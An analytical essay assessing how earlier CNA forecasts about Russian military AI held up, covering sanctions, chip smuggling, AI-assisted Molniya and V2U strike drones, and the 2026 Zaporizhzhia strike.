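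The absence of armed ground robots is much better evidence, because an armed robot is hard to hide from thousands of cameras. The analysts had seen only a few small robots and mine-clearing vehicles, some of them in videos that looked staged. In February 2023 Dmitry Rogozin, a former head of Russia's space agency, announced that several Marker robots had reached eastern Ukraine. Edmonds and Bendett advised skepticism until there was more proof, and listed Marker as not present in a table comparing what they had expected with what they had seen. Of the table's 31 entries, 17 had appeared in Ukraine. The other 14 included the most ambitious projects, such as the Altius and Okhotnik combat drones and swarm technology.

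### How sanctions would do their damage

The 2021 report had described a field short of staff and dependent on foreign chips. *A Year's Reflection* explains how the war made both problems worse. Sanctions and the exit of Western companies cut off hardware and software, so Russian offices and companies had to replace ordinary computers before they could consider adding AI. Specialists who could do that work were leaving. Samsung and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also ended their partnerships, and Huawei partly withdrew because it feared US penalties for dealing with Russia. These losses left Russian AI companies more dependent on state grants, large state-owned corporations and, potentially, China.

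The evidence on emigration is the weakest part of this account. The analysts write that brain drain had "exponentially worsened", but they give no count and quote only one news article. They do show that the government was worried. It had offered tax exemptions and cheap mortgages without results, and was considering a Soviet-era rule that would make state-funded graduates work for three years at assigned organizations. The government also exempted IT workers from conscription for the war, according to DFRLab's *Russia's digital tech isolationism* (2024).

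An item in the newsletter of 7 September 2022 describes how US sanctions affected the Skolkovo Foundation, which supports technology startups, and its partner university, Skoltech. The United States had blacklisted both on 2 August. Skoltech could no longer buy from American suppliers or pay in dollars. It could not pay its membership fee to the international alliance that sets standards for the mobile network equipment it was developing. The United States also sanctioned the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, partly for its work on military drones. But the item also quotes the head of a Russian telecommunications company, who thought firms had already learned to get around such restrictions and that the work would continue at a higher cost.

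As part of its response, the Russian government gave 990 million rubles, about $16.5 million, to two AI training programs in July 2022. One would retrain more than 6,400 adults by 2024, mostly through a one-year online course, and the other would teach at least 100,000 schoolchildren. Deputy prime minister Chernyshenko put the shortage of AI specialists at 5,000, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. A year of online classes does not replace an experienced engineer who has emigrated, even if the programs train more people than the shortage requires. The finance ministry also proposed a 30 percent income tax on people who had moved abroad but still worked remotely for Russian companies, which could push them to quit those jobs, their last professional tie to the country.

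In August 2022 the MOD also announced a department for AI in weapons development, which was to bring together projects scattered across its own offices, research institutes and arms companies. The ministry had already announced an AI department in 2021, with its own budget and a planned start that December, according to Space War's *Drones over Ukraine*. In September 2022 the government launched the National AI Center to carry out the national strategy, track progress and advise companies and ministries. The CNA analysts expected existing military AI projects to report to the MOD's new department, but they had no results from either body to assess.

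### A "bleak" outlook

*A Year's Reflection* ends by calling the outlook for AI and autonomy in Russia "bleak". The paper makes several predictions that are specific enough to test:

- Russia was even less likely than before to achieve a technological breakthrough in the field.
- Its commercial and academic AI would not match that of the United States or China in the medium term.
- Its AI companies would come under more pressure and rely more on the state and large corporations.
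- Sanctions would have a lasting effect on its ability to develop and field AI-enabled weapons, and its trouble acquiring useful combat drones would probably persist.

The analysts attached no dates or probabilities to these predictions. The first two were fairly safe, since Russia had been far behind before the war. The prediction about weapons was riskier, because the war that brought the sanctions also increased the military's demand for drones and AI. Zysk made that point in 2023, and *A Year's Reflection* notes strong incentives to develop Russian substitutes quickly. The paper does not consider that a country with a weak AI industry can still build a drone that needs only a cheap imported processor and a modest program. By April 2026, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar 2026) was describing a gradual Russian move toward autonomous decision-making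 on the battlefield.

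## AI-guided drones and plans for future war, 2024 to 2026

Bendett returned to Russian military AI in *The Role of AI in Russia’s Confrontation with the West*, a report CNAS published on 3 May 2024. As in 2021, the MOD mainly wanted AI to handle information. Drones would collect data, and software would sort it and advise commanders. The ministry was also working on AI for loitering munitions, other drones and some ground robots. Bendett thought Russia was likely to use AI in controlling its nuclear forces too.

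Bendett could not establish how much of this had reached the front. The war had exposed a gap between Russia's claims about its weapons and their performance, and he expected the same of AI. Less public information had also been available since the invasion. The MOD's main program for military robots, which dates from 2014, is secret, although Russia published a 2022 concept for AI weapons at the United Nations in March 2023. Bendett's statement that the military is giving loitering munitions AI capabilities is therefore best read as a description of development work, not as confirmation of use in Ukraine.

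He was less pessimistic about Russian AI than the CNA team had been in 2022. He thought sanctions were constraining it "to a certain extent". He expected Russia to trail the United States and China and rely on Chinese technology, but to keep capabilities that could trouble the West. He also warned that if Moscow felt it was falling behind, it might accept greater risks in deploying AI.

### New technology for an old strategy

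In August 2025 CNA published *Russian Concepts of Future Warfare Based on Lessons from the Ukraine War*, a 74-page study by Michael Petersen, Paul Schwartz and Gabriela Iveliz Rosa-Hernandez. None of them had co-written the 2021 report. They examined what Russia's military elite had learned from three years of war on land, at sea and in the air. They relied mainly on military journals such as *Voennaya Mysl*, but also used think-tank papers, newspapers and official doctrine.

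The elite had changed few of its views. Russian writers admitted that the army could not break through with tanks and infantry, that the Black Sea Fleet had lost control of its waters and that the air force had never dominated the sky. But they mostly blamed bad planning, poor execution and unexpected Western aid, and kept their prewar concepts. On land, they described a "transparent battlefield", where sensors spot any large formation and precision weapons hit it. They proposed a bigger army that could blind those sensors and then maneuver as before. They looked to AI, new uncrewed systems and better tactics to make the old strategy work, an outlook that Petersen and his co-authors call "a peculiar mixture of confirmation bias and technological fetishism".

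Military journals are a better source for what officers think about AI than for what the army is doing with it. Bendett said in late 2025 that Russian academic papers on military AI had become generally superficial, and that three-quarters of a paper might be a summary of Western programs. Some prominent Russians have also gone further than the typical author in the study. In January 2026 Yuri Baluyevsky, a former chief of the General Staff, and the analyst Ruslan Pukhov argued that the tank was now more a target than a weapon and that cheap, expendable robots were the future. Leonid Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* describes their article and the state armament program for 2027 to 2036, which Russia completed in December 2025. The program includes plans for AI in nuclear forces, air defense, command systems, electronic warfare and robots. It is classified, so outsiders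 cannot tell how much money is allocated to each item.

The executive summary of the CNA study does not cover human control of weapons, the issue on which Russian officials and officers had differed in 2021. In his CNAS report, Bendett found that Russian military writers wanted people to stay firmly in charge for now but expected technology to replace them eventually, though they gave no date.

### How AI guides a Russian drone

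Electronic jamming gives Russian engineers a practical reason to put AI on drones. It can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator and block satellite navigation. One solution is to control the drone through a long optical fiber, which Russia introduced in 2024 and Ukraine soon copied. The fiber is immune to jamming, but its weight reduces the drone's payload and endurance. The other solution is a small onboard computer that takes over some of the operator's work.

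The computer's first task is to navigate without satellites. Technicians load it with images of the terrain before launch. In flight, a camera films the ground, and software can compare the footage with the stored images to keep the drone on course. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS found that the V2U, a strike drone with a range of about 40 to 60 kilometers, also carries a laser altimeter, which measures its height and helps it fly low.

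The second job is image recognition. A neural network learns from many example pictures and then marks similar objects in the live video. The V2U reportedly uses YOLOv5, a publicly available program for detecting objects. Bondar writes that it recognizes vehicles, infrastructure and people by contrast, shape and motion instead of classifying them. That description is odd because YOLOv5 assigns a class to each object it detects.

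Target lock is simpler and much more common. In the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing strike drone made of foam and plywood, it works like this:

- The operator sees an object on the video feed and selects it as the target.
- The software remembers what the object looks like and finds it again in each new frame, even if it moves.
- The drone corrects its course to keep flying toward the object.
- If jamming cuts the radio link, the drone carries on and attacks without further instructions.

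Target-lock software does not need to identify the object it is following as a tank or a tractor. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published by the Institute for the Study of War in June 2025, reports that machine-vision drones in general could not yet tell targets apart and still depended on people. A drone with target lock is therefore semi-autonomous under the US definitions.

According to Bondar, every mass-produced version of the Molniya now has basic AI functions. The drone reportedly cost about $300 at first and up to $5,000 with better optics and satellite communications, compared with about $50,000 for a Lancet. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025 but only 400 Lancets. The launch figures don't measure hits, but they show that simple AI has spread well beyond a few test models. An unnamed defense-industry source told TASS in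 August 2025 that all new drone models in the combat zone had automatic target lock, though the source had an interest in saying so and "all" is probably too strong.

The evidence on the Lancet has improved since 2022, when outsiders had little beyond advertising and one commentator's account. A Lancet operator has since described switching on a feature called "Ira" for the final approach. Bondar traced the name to IRRA, software that the manufacturer, Zala, uses on civilian drones to inspect pipelines and spot fires. The Lancet's target is still chosen at a ground station. Zala says that a Lancet hit a fast Ukrainian sea drone, but Ukrainian specialists who watched the video thought a person had steered the Lancet to the end.

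In late 2025, Bendett similarly told Scott Douglas Jacobsen in an interview, *How Ukraine Became the World’s Most Recorded War*, that people still controlled most drones on both sides. He knew of reports of small-scale AI use, with human oversight of attacks, but had not seen fully autonomous swarms or widespread independent systems. He also said that onboard computers could respond poorly to quick changes on the battlefield. In August 2026 he discussed drone warfare on the Drone Wars Podcast. CNAS's *Russia Technology Expert Says Ukraine's Drone War Erased the Front Line* (2026) announced the interview on 19 August, five days before news broke of a strike that raised the question of autonomy more sharply.

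### The V2U and the strike on Zaporizhzhia

In an April 2026 report, Bondar went further than Bendett had, concluding that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, the V2U. The best evidence comes from V2Us that Ukraine recovered in 2025. Those from June and July contained modems for mobile networks, so an operator could have communicated with them. Those from October and November had no modem or other external link, but they did have an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer powerful enough to run image-recognition software.

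The evidence for how the drones behave is weaker. Bondar describes an attack in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then struck together. But V2Us still carried modems then, so an operator may have redirected them. Bondar also suggests that V2Us recognize one another by markings painted on their wings, which would let them fly as a group without radio, but acknowledges that this is an inference.

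On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported on 24 August that AI had guided the drone responsible, a Molniya. Meduza's summary of the investigation, *NYT* (2026), lists the evidence. The drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Molniyas recovered in the city had cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for contacting an operator. On one unencrypted computer, Ukrainian experts found terrain images and code that they said showed which kinds of targets the drone had been trained to attack.

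The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering, but they do not prove that a drone chose its target, since even a simple machine can fly to a point set before launch. The code is therefore the crucial evidence, and only Ukrainian experts have described it. These experts showed the reporters two other drones from the attack that had AI computers, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

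Whether the drone was autonomous also depends on what counts as its target. Investigators believe that an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a gas station, where it picks out something like a propane tank by itself. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) also says that operators directed the aircraft toward its destination. The drone was arguably semi-autonomous if the target was the gas station, which a person selected, but autonomous if the target was the tank. A V2U that searches an area for anything worth hitting, as Bondar describes, would be a clearer example of autonomy.

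In *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, Brendan Ruberry (2026) reports that experts consider the three deaths the first Russia had caused without a human in the loop. This is uncertain because Bondar had written of civilian casualties from the V2U three months earlier, though "casualties" can mean people who were only wounded.

The case has less independent support than the number of articles suggests, because several of them link to or quote Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic warfare expert who advises President Zelenskyy. Bondar and Meduza both link to his Telegram channel. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) reports that he told an interviewer Russia was ahead of Ukraine in AI-guided drones and had used V2Us against gas stations in Kharkiv in May 2026. Ukrainian sources also disagree about what comes next. Beskrestnov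 said in September that it was only a matter of time before Shaheds used AI to identify targets, while Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* says the Geran-4, which Russia unveiled in 2026, finds and strikes targets by itself.

Even with these doubts, Russia has more likely than not used drones that make the final choice of target. Ukraine has physical evidence from two types of drone, and the necessary parts are cheap and easy to combine. Russia does not publicly acknowledge the V2U, and Bendett said that what he knew of it came mainly from Ukrainian sources. This is a serious handicap for a program based on reading Russian sources.

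### Western chips in Russian drones

Bondar counted 705 AI-related components from Russian uncrewed systems, including processors, memory and sensors. U.S. companies accounted for more than half of the total, and for 57 percent of the processors and 69 percent of the memory. Chinese companies accounted for less than 9 percent of the total. Most of the parts were ordinary commercial electronics. The count shows whose products the parts were, but not who sold them to Russia.

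The Jetson Orin costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but Ruberry notes that buyers can get it through resale markets. Bendett called Russia's supply of chips and other electronics "quite resilient" and named Turkey as an important transit country, along with others in the Caucasus, Central Asia and the Gulf.

Russian drones clearly use smuggled or resold Western chips, but it is much less certain that large military data centers do too. For larger computers, Sokolov points to the Delta Sprut XL, a Russian server that appeared in December 2025. Its datasheet lists Intel processors and support for up to 20 Nvidia H200 chips, all banned from export to Russia, and the manufacturer's founder has admitted relying on foreign chips. But the datasheet does not show how many servers the company has built, and Sokolov names no military customer.

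### Which forecasts held

Later evidence can test the predictions in *A Year's Reflection*, at least in part.

| Prediction | Result by late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| A technological breakthrough had become less likely | Held |
| Commercial and academic AI would not match that of the US or China | Held |
| AI companies would rely more on the state and large corporations | Cannot be judged |
| Sanctions would have a lasting effect on AI-enabled weapons | Failed for small drones; cannot be judged for the rest |
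| Trouble acquiring useful combat drones would probably persist | Held for large drones, failed for cheap ones |

A center that the Russian government set up at the Higher School of Economics estimates that Russia is three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI. The US Army's T2COM (2025) also judged that Russia's AI sector was lagging. The V2U combines a foreign computer with public software, so although it may be new as a weapon, it is not much of a scientific breakthrough.

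The state has taken more control of AI. In February 2026 Putin created a presidential commission on the technology that includes the defense minister and the head of the FSB security service. This does not show that AI companies depend on state money, and there are no good figures on how much of their income comes from the state. The Molniya drone also does not fit a simple account of state dependence, because volunteers developed it in garages before the government paid for mass production.

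Large drones have done about as badly as the CNA team expected. Ukraine has repeatedly shot down the Orion, and Bondar found that it works much like an ordinary remotely piloted aircraft. Its manufacturer, Kronshtadt, promised a combat drone called Grom that would control a swarm of up to ten smaller ones, but nobody has seen such a swarm in use. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

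The most important error was the prediction about sanctions. Four years later, Russia was launching thousands of drones a month with some AI on board, and had probably begun to use a few that select targets. Sanctions may have made the drones more expensive or less reliable, but nobody can know what Russia would have built without sanctions.

The best defense of the analysts is that hardly anyone else foresaw this. Bendett points out that before 2022, plans for war barely included first-person-view drones, which operators fly through a live video feed. As late as March 2025, Bondar told Scott Nover in an interview, *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that "killer robots" were not yet in use in Ukraine. ISW made the same judgment in the title of its publication that June. Its analysts date the growing focus on machine-vision drones to at least mid-2023,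 which is also consistent with the CNA team's failure to find any AI in 2022. The team also predicted a "lasting effect", not a complete halt.

I find this defense convincing on timing but not on sanctions. The analysts knew in 2022 that Russian companies were getting around the restrictions, and a computer that fits in a drone is far easier to smuggle than chip-factory equipment. Bendett's 2024 warning about greater risk-taking has held up better, because Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia, a large city, since May 2026. His explanation, that Moscow would act out of a sense of weakness, is still unproven.

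### Who publishes on the subject now

CNA now publishes little on Russian AI and drones. CNA (2026) lists highlights of its public work from October 2025 to March 2026. The two studies on Russia cover nuclear weapons in Belarus and military medicine, and the only drone study is about Chinese swarms. The list is selective, ends in March and leaves out classified research, so the program may still be working on the subject.

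Other institutes have released more public research. CSIS published Bondar's study and *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* (2026), which updates an important part of CNA's 2021 report: Russia no longer prioritizes building a single, comprehensive automated command system. ISW regularly covers changes in Russian drones, such as the use of Orlans and Molniyas to carry smaller drones toward their targets. FPRI's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) examines how Russian units copied Ukrainian innovations and used them on a larger scale in 2025, without achieving a decisive breakthrough.

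Bondar's CSIS study also goes beyond the methods of the CNA newsletter, drawing on more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, some of them closed or semi-closed, and on interviews with Ukrainian military personnel. Bendett remains active but publishes much of his work elsewhere. *Russia's Way of War, Part 3* (2025), from the Swedish research center SCEEUS, includes his paper on the civilians who supply Russian troops with drones.
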